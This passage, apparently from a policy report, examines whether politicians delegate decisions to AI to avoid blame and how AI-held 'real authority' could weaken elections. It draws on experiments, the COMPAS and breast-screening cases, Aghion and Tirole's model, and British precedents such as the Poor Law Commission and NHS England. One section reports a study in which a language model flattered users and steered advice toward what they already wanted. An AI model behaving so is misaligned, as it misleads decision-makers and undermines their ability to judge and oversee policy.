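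Both studies asked about organisations or authorities, and people may judge an elected politician differently from the office she runs. In the latest work on generative AI, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors assessed the user of an AI system, the company that deployed it and the victim as parties to a civil trial. The same design would suit a study of a minister, a supplier and a claimant. None of these experiments tested how people respond when an elected politician lets generative AI make a public decision that goes wrong.

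Surveys suggest that such a politician could lose support before anything went wrong. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in the UK and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to it. Politicians may also lose support for using AI in campaigns. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites earlier research in which most people thought using AI to contact voters broke accepted norms. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found a more mixed response to AI in tax, welfare and policing, where hearing about its efficiency raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control.

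Comparing the blame a politician avoids with the credit she gives up leaves out voters' disapproval of delegation itself. If that disapproval is strong, a politician who wants to avoid blame would do better to use AI quietly. But then she couldn't blame the software without first telling voters about it, in the middle of a scandal.

### Risk scores in a Wisconsin county

Officials' use of software is harder to study than respondents' opinions of it. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, examined Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, which contracted in 2009 for COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. They read official documents and interviewed six people, including court officials, lawyers and administrators.

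The researchers had expected blame avoidance to matter a great deal, because a judge faces public anger if someone he releases commits a serious crime, and he can cite a score in his defense. But none of the people they interviewed mentioned protection from blame. They talked about uncertainty instead. One said that a judge without such tools might as well throw a dart at a board. Others said that the score sped up plea negotiations and helped keep low-risk people out of jail.

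This is weak evidence that the motive was absent. Hartmann and Wenzelburger did not ask about blame directly because the subject was sensitive, and they acknowledge that people may have chosen not to mention it. The changes in behaviour they describe fit either motive. Prosecutors became more willing to offer lenient agreements to people with low scores, as one would expect whether the score gave them useful information or an excuse in case the person reoffended.

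The score also became hard to ignore. One interviewee said that judges now began by asking whether anyone had done a COMPAS assessment, and that a lawyer who answered "no" needed a reason. That expectation protects everyone in the courtroom from blame, but it could also have developed because people sincerely believed in the tool.

Research on bail in Kentucky leaves the same doubt. The economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm raised the likelihood of a lenient decision by about 50% in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. If they do, the experiments with the drunk driver suggest that they are mistaken, but the belief can still motivate their decisions.

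The reasons for buying the software are clearer, and avoiding blame is not prominent among them. Eau Claire's previous risk tool predicted reoffending poorly, and a federal agency was offering technical help. Some interviewees also mentioned the cost of imprisonment, which had come up when the county was planning a new jail. Officials who adopted the software for these reasons could still have found later that it shielded them from blame.

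### The missing breast-screening invitations in England

On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, the British health secretary, told parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 had left an estimated 450,000 women in England without an invitation to their final breast screening. Between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. The statement became a well-known example of a politician blaming a machine. Bartlett built a Spectator article, *Why politicians love to blame an algorithm*, around it, but thought Hunt was probably right about the cause.

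He mostly wasn't. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which Hunt had commissioned, traced the problem chiefly to a November 2013 document that said women should receive invitations until they turned 71. The programme had never worked that way. Since the late 1980s it had invited women every three years according to the calendar year of their birth. A woman who had her first screening at 49, in the year she turned 50, would have her seventh and last at 67. When her area's turn came round three years later, she would still be 70, but the programme did not invite her because she would turn 71 during that year. She had therefore missed a screening under the 2013 document, but not under the programme's usual practice.

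The algorithm belonged to a research trial called AgeX, which tested whether screening women outside the normal age range would help them. The trial's team told Public Health England, the agency in charge, that the algorithm was not excluding women from the normal programme. The agency nonetheless treated the 2013 document as policy and applied it to women who had been due for screening as early as 2009. According to the Independent Breast Screening Review, the number of women affected fell to 195,565 in June and later to about 122,000. (The National Audit Office (2019) gives the June figure as 174,000.)

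The review found that only about 5,000 women had missed a screening they were due under the usual practice. It attributed these cases to staff errors in using awkward computer systems and to a mismatch between an algorithm and the way the programme invited women. So the software played a part, but a far smaller one than the announcement suggested.

Hunt's conduct does not look much like an attempt to shift blame onto the algorithm. He repeated the advice he had received, and the review concluded that it was right to make the announcement on that advice. He also chose the highest available estimate of the number of women affected. In the debate recorded in the House of Commons' *Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), he apologised on behalf of the government, admitted that oversight of screening had not been good enough and spoke of "administrative incompetence".

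The explanation was still convenient. The algorithm dated from 2009, before Hunt became health secretary in 2012, whereas officials wrote the faulty document while he was in charge. The review found no sign that any minister had decided on the change, and none of the three organisations responsible for screening could explain how the document had been approved. Calling the problem an "algorithm failure" made confusion between those organisations sound like a technical fault. In the debate, a fellow Conservative called it an "unfortunate IT event", and the opposition's health spokesman praised Hunt's candour. It is impossible to say whether MPs were gentle because Hunt blamed an algorithm or because he apologised.

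The case is evidence of how people explain a failure afterwards. Researchers introduced the algorithm to run a trial, not to protect a minister from blame for a contested decision. In that respect it differs from Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments.

### What would show that blame drove adoption

The prediction was that politicians will hand decisions to AI partly so that they can blame it. The German game and the Chinese survey suggest that delegating to a machine can reduce blame in some settings, while the Dutch experiment and the story of the judge suggest that it does so only slightly or not at all in others. There is even less evidence that people delegate to machines in order to avoid blame. For human delegates, the best evidence of this motive is that dictators in the Zurich experiment delegated far more often when receivers could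 punish them. Feier and colleagues let participants punish in every version of their game, so the game can't show whether the threat of punishment made the algorithm more attractive. The prediction remains plausible because politicians have used commissions to deflect blame, but no study described here shows a politician adopting AI for that purpose.

The best place to look for better evidence would be cabinet papers or advice to ministers written before a system was adopted. A sentence about the risk of criticism would prove little, since officials write one about almost every project. Much stronger evidence would be a record that a minister turned down an equally fast and accurate service run by her own staff because she would have to answer for its refusals, or that she asked officials to describe the software as making decisions that they were still making themselves. People who want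 to avoid blame have good reason not to write this down, so the lack of such a record would not settle the matter.

The timing of adoption is easier to observe. If ministries adopt software to avoid blame, we would expect them to introduce it shortly before they cut a benefit or tighten a rule, even where staff are keeping up with their work. Budget crises make this hard to test because they prompt both unpopular cuts and a search for cheaper administration in the same year. A useful study would compare two benefits with similar caseloads and costs, only one of which is about to be cut.

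The tasks a government chooses to automate may be the most revealing evidence of whether it wants to avoid blame. If granting and refusing a benefit take an official equally long, a ministry that only wants to save time has no reason to automate one before the other, but a ministry that wants to avoid blame has reason to automate the refusals and let the minister announce the awards. The Medicare trial's rules do the opposite, letting software approve requests but requiring a clinician to make every refusal. Those clinicians work for private companies, however, so the government can still blame someone else. Albania's plan to have Diella award public tenders fits the prediction better, because every award disappoints the losing bidders, although the prime minister remained legally responsible for Diella.

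## Would elections still change policy if AI systems designed and administered it?

How much control politicians lose by delegating depends largely on who knows enough to make a choice, whatever their motive. How much a newly elected government could change depends largely on that too.

Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They mainly had companies in mind, but they remarked that a country's president also "really controls only a small number" of the executive branch's decisions.

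### When a minister chooses and when she approves

In the model, a boss has the formal authority to choose among several projects, and a subordinate investigates them and proposes one. In a ministry, the boss could be the minister and the subordinate a team of civil servants or an AI system. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick at random.

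The minister finds out what each project would do with probability E. If she does, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate finds out with probability e. If only the subordinate knows, the minister approves the proposal, because it is likely to be of some use to her and choosing blind is dangerous. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

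(1 − E) × e

In an invented example, a minister with good advisers has E = 0.5 and her civil servants have e = 0.6. The civil servants in effect make (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 30% of the decisions. An AI system then takes over the analysis, and the minister and her advisers gradually come to know less about the subject. If E falls to 0.1 and e rises to 0.95, the system in effect makes (1 − 0.1) × 0.95 = 85.5% of the decisions, without any change in the law.

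Approving a proposal costs the minister nothing if she would have chosen the same project anyway. Aghion and Tirole allow for this with a "congruence" parameter, α. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the same project is best for both sides, and the minister gains nothing from the subordinate's favourite when it differs from hers. For software, which has no career or favourite project, α can stand for the chance that its recommendation matches what a fully informed minister would have picked. She then gets her preferred project with probability

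E + (1 − E) × e × α

| Who does the analysis | Minister chooses | Minister approves a proposal | Nothing happens | Minister gets her preferred project if α = 0.9 | Minister gets her preferred project if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants (E = 0.5, e = 0.6) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 77% | 65% |
| AI system (E = 0.1, e = 0.95) | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% | 87% | 53% |

After losing most of her real authority, the minister gets what she wants more often if the recommendations match her wishes nine times in ten, but less often if they match only half the time. With these numbers, she gains from the change whenever α is above about 0.72, even before counting the hours she saves. Giving up real authority is therefore not necessarily a mistake for a minister.

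In the model, the minister might also stop informing herself, because the benefit of doing so is proportional to 1 − αe, the chance that she would otherwise miss out on her preferred project. With α at 0.9, that chance falls from 0.46 to about 0.15 when the AI system replaces the civil servants, so a busy minister would sensibly turn to something else. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgent deadlines also make a boss more likely to approve proposals unread. The same can happen when several bosses share responsibility, because each may leave the checking to the others.

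One of their main results doesn't apply to AI. A human subordinate works less hard if he expects the boss to overrule him, so a boss may do better by staying uninformed or building a reputation for not interfering. Software doesn't become discouraged, so a minister could investigate everything an AI system proposes and reject half of it without making the next proposal any worse. She therefore has less reason to limit her scrutiny of the system than of her civil servants, provided she has the time.

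### What happens when another party wins

If an election replaces the minister with someone who wants different things, the effect on policy depends on whether α stays high for the new minister too.

Suppose the outgoing government set up the system, and its recommendations matched that government's wishes 90% of the time. If the new minister can give the system new instructions that work equally well, she gets her preferred project in 87% of cases, more than she would with the civil servants in the table. If the system is still set up to serve the old government's aims and its recommendations match her wishes only half the time, she gets her preferred project in 53% of cases. AI could therefore make elections matter more or less than they do now, and the law on who may decide would be the same in both cases.

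The new minister's suspicion offers some protection. If she believes that α has fallen to 0.5, the benefit of informing herself rises from about 0.15 to about 0.53, which gives her good reason to look closely at what she has inherited. It is worse if α has fallen and she doesn't know it, perhaps because the recommendations sound like her own programme.

The model is much simpler than a ministry. Its characters learn everything or nothing, whereas a real minister usually knows part of the answer. The model also doesn't show whether E would fall after a ministry adopted AI, or how quickly.

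Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by, for example, counting how often bosses overrule subordinates. They warn that a subordinate who expects to be overruled may never propose what he really wants, so a low count can reflect his obedience rather than his power. Similarly, a minister who accepts 98% of an AI system's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or somebody may have adjusted the system to recommend what she accepts. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation court, which avoids this problem. If lobbyists began to spend less time with ministers and more with whoever writes the system's instructions, that would be good evidence that real authority had moved.

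### Where a new government could still change course

If a government won an election on a promise to make disability benefits more generous, and AI already did much of the ministry's work, the government would encounter the AI system at several points. Some would be easier to change than others.

The ministry first has to list its options. A loss of choice is hardest to notice at this stage, because an option that nobody lists leaves no trace. A disputed example is the set of tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, which Marsh (2026) discusses in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. The tariffs included high rates on some very poor countries that rarely buy American products. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when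 asked how to "solve" trade deficits.

This doesn't prove that an official asked a chatbot, because the formula is simple enough for a person to have devised. Even if an official did ask, the election still made a large difference, because Trump had campaigned on tariffs and imposed them, and the chatbot would at most have supplied the rates. But the rates determined which countries suffered, and an adviser who knew the trade figures might have offered a different way to set them.

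A new government can widen the list by asking for the option it campaigned on, or by getting a second list from people or software with no connection to the first. A chatbot may be very willing to help with this. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) recorded 10,000 interactions between a language model and 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision, including support for public policies. The model framed its advice in ways that favoured what participants were already inclined to do. In all 30 tasks, it was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. A minister who got such advice would probably not find her programme blocked, but she might not learn what was wrong with it.

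Next, somebody has to draft the law. Bills are public, which helps the new government because opposition parties, charities and courts can all read the clause that defines who counts as disabled. It is harder to know which clause matters. If the definition requires a condition to have lasted 12 months, it may exclude most people recovering from strokes, and a minister who has promised them help needs somebody to tell her so before the vote. Once she knows, an AI system can rewrite the clause in seconds. Fast drafting could also give her more time to read, unless her colleagues respond by shortening the deadline.

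AI may help a new government most in applying the rules. Thousands of human caseworkers take months to learn a new rule, and some may resist it. An AI benefit system could apply the new rule to every claim from the same morning, as long as the ministry still has people who can enter it correctly. The danger is in the choices the rule leaves open, such as how much medical evidence is enough. A setting that the previous government chose to save money could remain in place after the election because the new minister does not know it exists.

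Aghion and Tirole's model suggests which of these settings would last. In one version, the boss can reverse a project after it has started, but she loses something if she does. She therefore steps in only when the stakes are higher than that loss. By this reasoning, a new government would rewrite the definition of disability but leave many small settings alone. Together, those small settings could make the benefit much less generous than voters expected.

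Finally, somebody has to judge whether the policy worked. If employment among disabled people rises after the reform, an AI system might credit the reform even though the whole economy was growing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that a language model's lack of caution about causes may do more harm because people rely too much on automated advice. It adds that language models, unlike older automated systems, give fluent explanations that make their advice seem more credible.

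Evaluation also affects the next election, because voters who want to reward or punish a government need to know what its policies did. If the system that designed a policy also evaluates it, it can repeat the same mistake in the evaluation. A new government can avoid this by having a statistical office or a university do the evaluation, or by introducing the reform in some regions first so that anyone can compare regions with and without it.

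### Do officials defer to machines?

The increase from 30% to 85.5% depends on the assumption that people who don't know the answer accept the system's. If officials ignore or resist advice from machines, the system would have much less real authority than it does in the model.

*Automation bias* is excessive reliance on automated output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first found it among people such as pilots, but it could plausibly affect civil servants too. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments that tested for it, conducted before today's language models were common in government. In the first, participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with contradictory evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from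 a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

The second experiment had the same result, and it also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence", and it occurred with both algorithmic and human advice. It did not appear in the third experiment, held with 1,345 civil servants after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, but they also differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

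*'Just like I thought'* found that Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system also trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust.

These experiments count against the idea that officials follow machines blindly, but they are less reassuring about elections, for two reasons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first two studies compared an algorithm with a human expert, and people may defer heavily to both. A minister who approves 85% of an AI system's proposals has lost real authority even if she would have approved 85% of an expert's. The police officers also had their own judgement to compare with the advice, which makes them informed in the model. An official who has never handled a case without the software would have nothing to compare the advice with.

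More recent evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by many scientists, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, citing evidence from medical diagnosis and other fields. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the United States Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public, and better calibrated in their views of AI. It attributes this to training in both general decision-making and AI. But people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much training would help a benefits office.

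The OECD's *AI in Government* reports an Ontario Securities Commission finding that small investors were most likely to follow advice from a human adviser who used AI. They showed no clear preference between advice from a human alone and advice from AI alone. Ministers may respond differently from small investors, but they rarely consult software themselves and usually hear from an official who has used it, which is the kind of advice the investors favoured.

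There is still little direct evidence about officials who use AI to design policy. The OECD warns that they may trust its output too readily (automation bias) or follow its advice only when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence), and calls for more research. The British Cabinet Office has studied everyday use. It built a toolkit for spotting risks in how staff use AI, and applied it to 6,000 government staff who used tools such as ChatGPT. The toolkit helped to identify problems including biased messages and staff who felt replaced. These findings do not show how often officials changed their minds because of the software, or how often they should have.

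On this evidence, an experienced official with time to think will often reject bad advice from a machine. The assumption of deference fits better when officials are new, rushed or have no view on the problem, which is also when E is low.

### Would voters react?

If AI reduced the effect of elections, voters might object and force politicians to take more interest. The most relevant experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), for which the political scientists Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read one description of tax administration, one of welfare benefits and one of bail decisions.

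The descriptions varied at random. In some, people did the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and mentioned only the benefits. The rest mentioned the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its human skills, that citizens could not effectively challenge decisions, or that nobody could see how the system reached them.

Hearing about AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or about a third of a standard deviation. It also made people feel less in control. Agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.48), or a quarter of a standard deviation.

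The risk paragraphs had a much larger effect. The average score for loss of control was 4.14 when people did the work. It rose to 5.43 with the paragraphs on dependency and opacity and to 5.36 with the one on contesting decisions, increases of more than 0.8 standard deviations. Trust fell below its level in the descriptions without AI, even though readers had also read about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

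Some of this effect must come from the paragraphs themselves, since people who have just read that the government can't function without AI will report a loss of control. The experiment also doesn't show how long the feeling would last or whether it would change anyone's vote. The smaller effect is in some ways more informative because it appeared in all three policy areas after a description that gave readers no reason to worry.

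Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency make AI popular, governments use more of it, and people then notice the risks and lose trust. The last step is uncertain because their experiment shows what happens when people learn about dependency, but not whether wider use would teach them about it. When an AI system drafts regulations or lists options for a minister, nearly everyone outside the ministry is unaware of it. They are in much the same position as the readers in the experiment who were told only about human officials.

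Together with the history of the euro, this suggests that delegation to AI would provoke a weaker reaction than the lenders' programmes, which coincided with a fall in turnout, though nobody has tested this inference. Delegation to AI would probably attract little notice, as the transfer of monetary policy to the European Central Bank did, unless a large failure suddenly revealed how much a ministry depended on its software. Voters might then react as strongly as the readers of the risk paragraphs did, but some years after the decisions that caused the failure.

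### Should people set the goals and machines choose the means?

Some philosophers would accept much of this loss of control. They argue that if voters care about results, it shouldn't matter that a machine works out how to achieve them. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) asks whether a society that discovered a "magical decision box" should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In this thought experiment, careful tests show that the policies are better than those of human experts, but nobody can work out how the box reasons.

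His argument for doing so has three premises. Politics should first identify a society's fundamental values and judge policies by them. The society should then carry out the policies that best meet that standard. And AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies, at least in some scientific, engineering and economic matters. If all three are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas, while people keep control of the goals.

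Sætra does not claim that the third premise is true yet, and writes that his argument is void until it is. His examples are modest. In one, a simulated "AI economist" devised taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality. In another, a project called WeBuildAI, people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, which made deliveries more efficient and made them seem fairer.

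He considers five objections. People may need political activity to live well, and a government may need participation to be legitimate. Machines may be unfit for moral decisions, may decide in ways nobody can see, and may leave nobody responsible when they go wrong. He replies to the first two objections that few citizens take part in making policy today, and that a debate about values alone would be easier to join than one about tax schedules. He also argues that a machine incapable of morality can't be corrupt either. He thinks the objections fail if the society keeps control of its goals, can supervise the system and has a backup.

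Sætra is not enthusiastic about replacing politicians. His *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* presents AI as a source of some hope and serious dangers. In an interview on Pondering AI, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that democracies always contain some technocracy, but that he would be wary of going "all out".

Critics of this division of labour mainly object that goals and means can't be fully separated. Greek voters in 2015 wanted to end austerity and to keep the euro. A decision box given both goals would also have needed instructions on how much unemployment to accept to stay in the euro, and for how long. Voters had never settled that, and many would have changed their minds as they heard the arguments. Weighting the two goals was the political decision, so whoever entered the weighting into the box would have held the real authority.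 This casts doubt on Sætra's claim that everyone would be equally excluded from making policy.

An AI system can optimise something well only if people agree on what counts as a good result and similar cases come up often enough to learn from. Processing tax returns meets both conditions. Abortion law doesn't meet the first, because people disagree about what the problem is, and more data would not change that. Economic policy in a financial crisis often doesn't meet the second, because each crisis differs from the last, even though nearly everyone wants more jobs.

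Sætra can answer part of this objection. He accepts that technical questions are also political, wants people to judge them against their deepest values, and imagines policies that change continuously as preferences do. Human officials also make value judgements that no voter approved, such as how long a disability must last before it counts, so the objection doesn't show that an official is always preferable to a machine. It does show that a government can't state its goals right after an election and then leave the system to pursue them on its own for four years.

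The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity goes further, arguing that AI cannot in principle take over the truly political part of politics, even with better data and more computing power, because machines and people decide in different ways. He considers both the fear and the hope that AI will replace democracy exaggerated. He may be right about what machines can do well, but Aghion and Tirole's model shows why this wouldn't protect elections. A minister who knows too little to choose for herself approves the proposal she is given, even if it is unwise. If Innerarity is right, it will sometimes be bad in a way she can't see.

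The philosopher John Danaher has argued that rule by algorithms is illegitimate because people can't understand how the algorithms decide. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to a breach of the public's rights or of what the government owes them. This is a useful correction, since few people understand how a weather forecast works and nobody's rights suffer. But if nobody can find out why a claimant lost her benefit, she has no good way to appeal and the opposition has no good way to campaign against the decision.

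### Could AI make oppositions stronger?

In the invented numbers for AI, the minister learned less as the system learned more. She might instead use AI to learn more herself. If it made studying a subject so much easier that E rose to 0.8 while e stayed at 0.95, the subordinate would in effect make 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, or 19%, of the decisions. That is less than the civil servants' 30% at the start, so the minister would have more real authority than before.

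Opposition parties and members of parliament could gain even more, because they start with less. An opposition party may have only a handful of policy researchers, while a ministry has thousands of staff. With AI, the party could draft a complete pension bill before an election, estimate its cost and search the government's bill for the clause that excludes people recovering from strokes. Mair thought that parties had become too weak to challenge experts, and cheap expertise would directly reduce that weakness. If parties took office with their own workable plans, elections might change policy more than they do now.

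This case rests on reasoning from the model, since there is no good evidence yet that AI has made any parliament better at checking a government. It also depends on members of parliament having independent information, because the minister's knowledge in the model is independent of the subordinate's. A member who asks the same system that advised the ministry is likely to get the same three options as the ministry, with the same fourth option missing. She will feel better informed but will hardly be better able to choose. Flattery makes this worse, because a party that asks a chatbot whether its pension plan will work may get the answer it hoped for.

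Access to data is the other obstacle. A ministry's system can draw on the records of every claimant, while the opposition's has only published statistics. The two could therefore give very different estimates of a reform's cost, and the ministry's would usually be better. Parliament could narrow the gap by giving its committees their own system, built by a different supplier, with access to anonymised records and the instructions the ministry gave its system. The opposition could then see which assumptions the government had made and tell voters before the election which ones it would change.

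## What returned decisions from appointed bodies to elected politicians?

A party can win an election with a clear and workable policy and then find that an appointed body makes the decision. In Britain, Parliament can abolish almost any public body by passing an ordinary Act, so the law rarely prevents politicians from taking the decision back. Yet governments usually leave these bodies alone. In the three cases below, governments intervened because of a scandal in the 1840s, mass protest in 1935, and ministers' own wish for control since 2025.

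### The Poor Law Commission and the Andover scandal

Until 1834, each parish in England and Wales taxed its residents to support its own poor, at a total cost of about £7 million a year. The Poor Law Amendment Act put three commissioners, who could not sit in Parliament, in charge of the system. They could group parishes into unions, tell the elected local guardians how to run their workhouses, and dismiss paid staff, but the Act barred them from ordering relief for any particular person. The royal commission that proposed the arrangement wanted the same rules everywhere and thought local officials gave in too easily to people who asked for help. The arrangement also gave ministers some distance from the harsh policy of making relief so unpleasant that only the desperate would accept it.

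The policy was hated from the start. Crowds in the north of England rioted against it in 1837 and 1838, and The Times campaigned against it for years. The Commission survived, even though Parliament had set it up for only five years and so had regular chances to let it lapse. Many Conservative candidates attacked the Poor Law in the 1841 election, which their party won. The new government then renewed the Commission for another five years, because the leaders of both main parties supported its work.

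A scandal in Andover, a market town in Hampshire, finally damaged the Commission. Inmates of the workhouse there had to crush old bones for fertiliser, and some were so hungry that they ate the marrow and gristle. One of the local guardians, Hugh Mundy, failed to persuade his colleagues to stop it. In August 1845 Thomas Wakley, a radical MP, raised the matter in the House of Commons. The home secretary had to answer for the workhouse there, although he did not run it. The Commission sent an assistant commissioner, Henry Parker, to investigate. It later pressed him to resign, and he published his own account.

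In March 1846 the Commons appointed a select committee, which heard witnesses for months. One was Edwin Chadwick, the Commission's secretary, who had long been at odds with the commissioners. The committee's report that August criticised the management of the workhouse and the commissioners' treatment of Parker. In July 1847, two years after Wakley's question and 13 years after the Commission was created, Parliament passed an Act to replace it with a Poor Law Board, whose president could sit in Parliament.

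MPs could now question the person in charge, but the policy hardly changed. The Commission had already banned bone crushing. Local boards of guardians, which lasted until 1930, went on running workhouses under central rules.

Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist, argued in *The English Constitution* (1867) that an independent department without a defender in the Commons could not last, because Parliament "always poked at it, till it made it impossible". By his account, a minister in Parliament protected the administration of the Poor Law better than independence had. If he was right, delegation can make an unpopular policy more fragile, since MPs who have nobody to question may attack the organisation instead.

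The Andover scandal explains when and how the Commission was replaced more than why it ended. The Commission's powers were due to expire in 1847, so ministers would have had to defend it that year anyway, and Chadwick's quarrel with the commissioners had already weakened it. The change was not a victory for voters either, since the pressure came from newspapers, a dissident guardian and members of a Parliament that a small part of the population had elected. None of the inmates could vote, and neither could most men or any women in Britain.

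### The Unemployment Assistance Board and the standstill of 1935

In the early 1930s, local council committees made means-tested payments to people whose unemployment insurance had run out. Some committees paid nearly everyone the full rate. In 1932 the National Government, a Conservative-dominated coalition, replaced the committees in Rotherham and County Durham with its own commissioners. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor, feared that parties would bid against each other for the votes of the unemployed, and he wanted to take the subject out of party politics. The Unemployment Act 1934 therefore gave the task to an appointed Unemployment Assistance Board. Its officers would decide each claim, and the board would draw up a national scale of payments, which the minister of labour had to put before Parliament.

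Parliament approved the first scale in December 1934. Ministers had said that it would cost more overall than the old arrangements, but when the board began to use it on 7 January 1935, many families received less than their council had paid them. The losses were especially large in places with generous committees, such as South Wales. The rules on rent and on the earnings of adult children living at home cut some payments sharply.

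Protests spread within weeks. On Sunday 3 February, huge crowds marched in South Wales, 300,000 people by some estimates. The next day a crowd in which women were prominent broke into the board's office in Merthyr Tydfil. Government MPs had also been complaining. On 5 February the minister of labour, Oliver Stanley, announced that claimants would get the new rate or the old one, whichever was higher. A short Act put this "standstill" into law later that month. The government gave way in just over four weeks, despite having won 554 of the 615 seats in the Commons in 1931.

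The board survived. It drew up another scale, with ministers closely involved, and phased it in from November 1936, a year after the next general election. Its successors administered means-tested benefits for decades. Ministers had taken back one decision, how much claimants should receive, and left the board to process the claims.

Protest worked here partly because the harm was easy to see. Many people lost money at the same time, each knew what they had been paid the week before, and everyone knew who had changed the amount. Chamberlain had hoped to keep ministers out of such decisions, but the protesters' MPs could hold Stanley responsible because he had presented the scale to Parliament.

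An earlier protest against the means test had failed. In 1932, hunger marchers brought a petition to London that they said had a million signatures, but the police seized it and the means test stayed. The government had chosen the means test deliberately and was prepared to defend it. Many of the cuts in 1935 went further than the government had intended, so it could withdraw them without admitting that the policy was wrong. The standstill is therefore good evidence that protest can reverse a result ministers did not want, but weaker evidence that it can reverse one they wanted.

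### NHS England and a government that wanted control

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 put an appointed body, soon known as NHS England, in charge of running the health service in England day to day. Andrew Lansley, the Conservative health secretary behind the Act, thought that ministers interfered too much in the work of doctors and hospitals. Under the Act, ministers were to set objectives and a budget and leave the rest to managers.

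According to the Institute for Government, a research organisation in London, NHS England's chief executive, Simon Stevens, also "pretty much annexed policy making". Aghion and Tirole's model would predict something like this, since an organisation that runs a service learns things that a minister does not know. Frustrated ministers took a legal power in 2022 to direct NHS England, and the health department used more and more civil servants to monitor it. Ministers had thus begun to recover control three years before the government announced the body's abolition, but this left two sets of officials working on the same subjects.

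Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and his health secretary, Wes Streeting, announced in March 2025 that they would abolish NHS England. No scandal or protest had forced them to. Starmer said he was bringing the management of the NHS "back into democratic control", National Health Executive reported. Civil Service World's *DHSC sets out leadership plans for NHS England ‘merger’* reports that he saw no reason why an arm's-length body should make decisions about £200 billion of spending. Streeting's statement to the Commons, *NHS England*, was mostly about waste. He said that NHS England and the health department duplicated each other's work, employed more than twice as many people as in 2010, and would save hundreds of millions of pounds a year by merging.

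Blame probably also played a part. British voters tend to hold the government responsible for the NHS whoever runs it, so a health secretary who leaves decisions to an appointed body gives up control but escapes little of the blame for long waiting lists. Nuffield Trust's *Scrapping NHS England won’t cure the health service’s ills* (2025) says that ministers hoped for more control so that they could respond to public dismay at poor performance. Streeting came closest to saying this when he described himself as standing "at the peak of this enormous mountain of accountability". But he was agreeing with local managers who complained of too much control from the top, and he did not mention being blamed for decisions he could not make. The evidence is consistent with his wanting power to match his responsibility, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation that he wanted to save money.

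Abolition needs an Act of Parliament, and the government that promised it ended before one was passed. The Health Bill reached the Commons in May 2026. Streeting left office that month, and James Murray held the post for two months before a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave it to Yvette Cooper, according to Healthcare Management's *Burnham appoints Yvette Cooper as health secretary*. The Commons passed the bill in September. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) still showed it in the House of Lords on 26 November, more than 20 months after abolition was announced.

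There was little disagreement about the principle. In the Commons committee, the minister in charge of the bill said there was "substantial agreement about the central proposition", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2026). It was harder to decide who would do the work afterwards. Hoddinott, in *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?*, describes a deadlock between health department officials, who wanted to absorb everything, and NHS England's leaders, who wanted to keep the running of hospitals at some distance from politicians. Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, warned that the NHS would "grind to a halt" without some operational independence. Staff told Hoddinott that the Starmer government had stopped making substantive decisions soon after the announcement.

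A government that takes back decisions also needs staff who know how to carry them out. In March 2025, Civil Service World reports, NHS England had about 15,000 staff and the core of the health department about 3,500, and ministers wanted to halve the combined number. NHS England pays its staff much more than the department does, and Hoddinott reports a real risk that important people would leave rather than become civil servants. If Head Topics' *Yvette Cooper Creates New Quango to Replace NHS England* is right, the government's latest response is to set up another appointed body to help it close NHS England. This temporary "special health authority" would employ the staff until the department takes over in April 2027.

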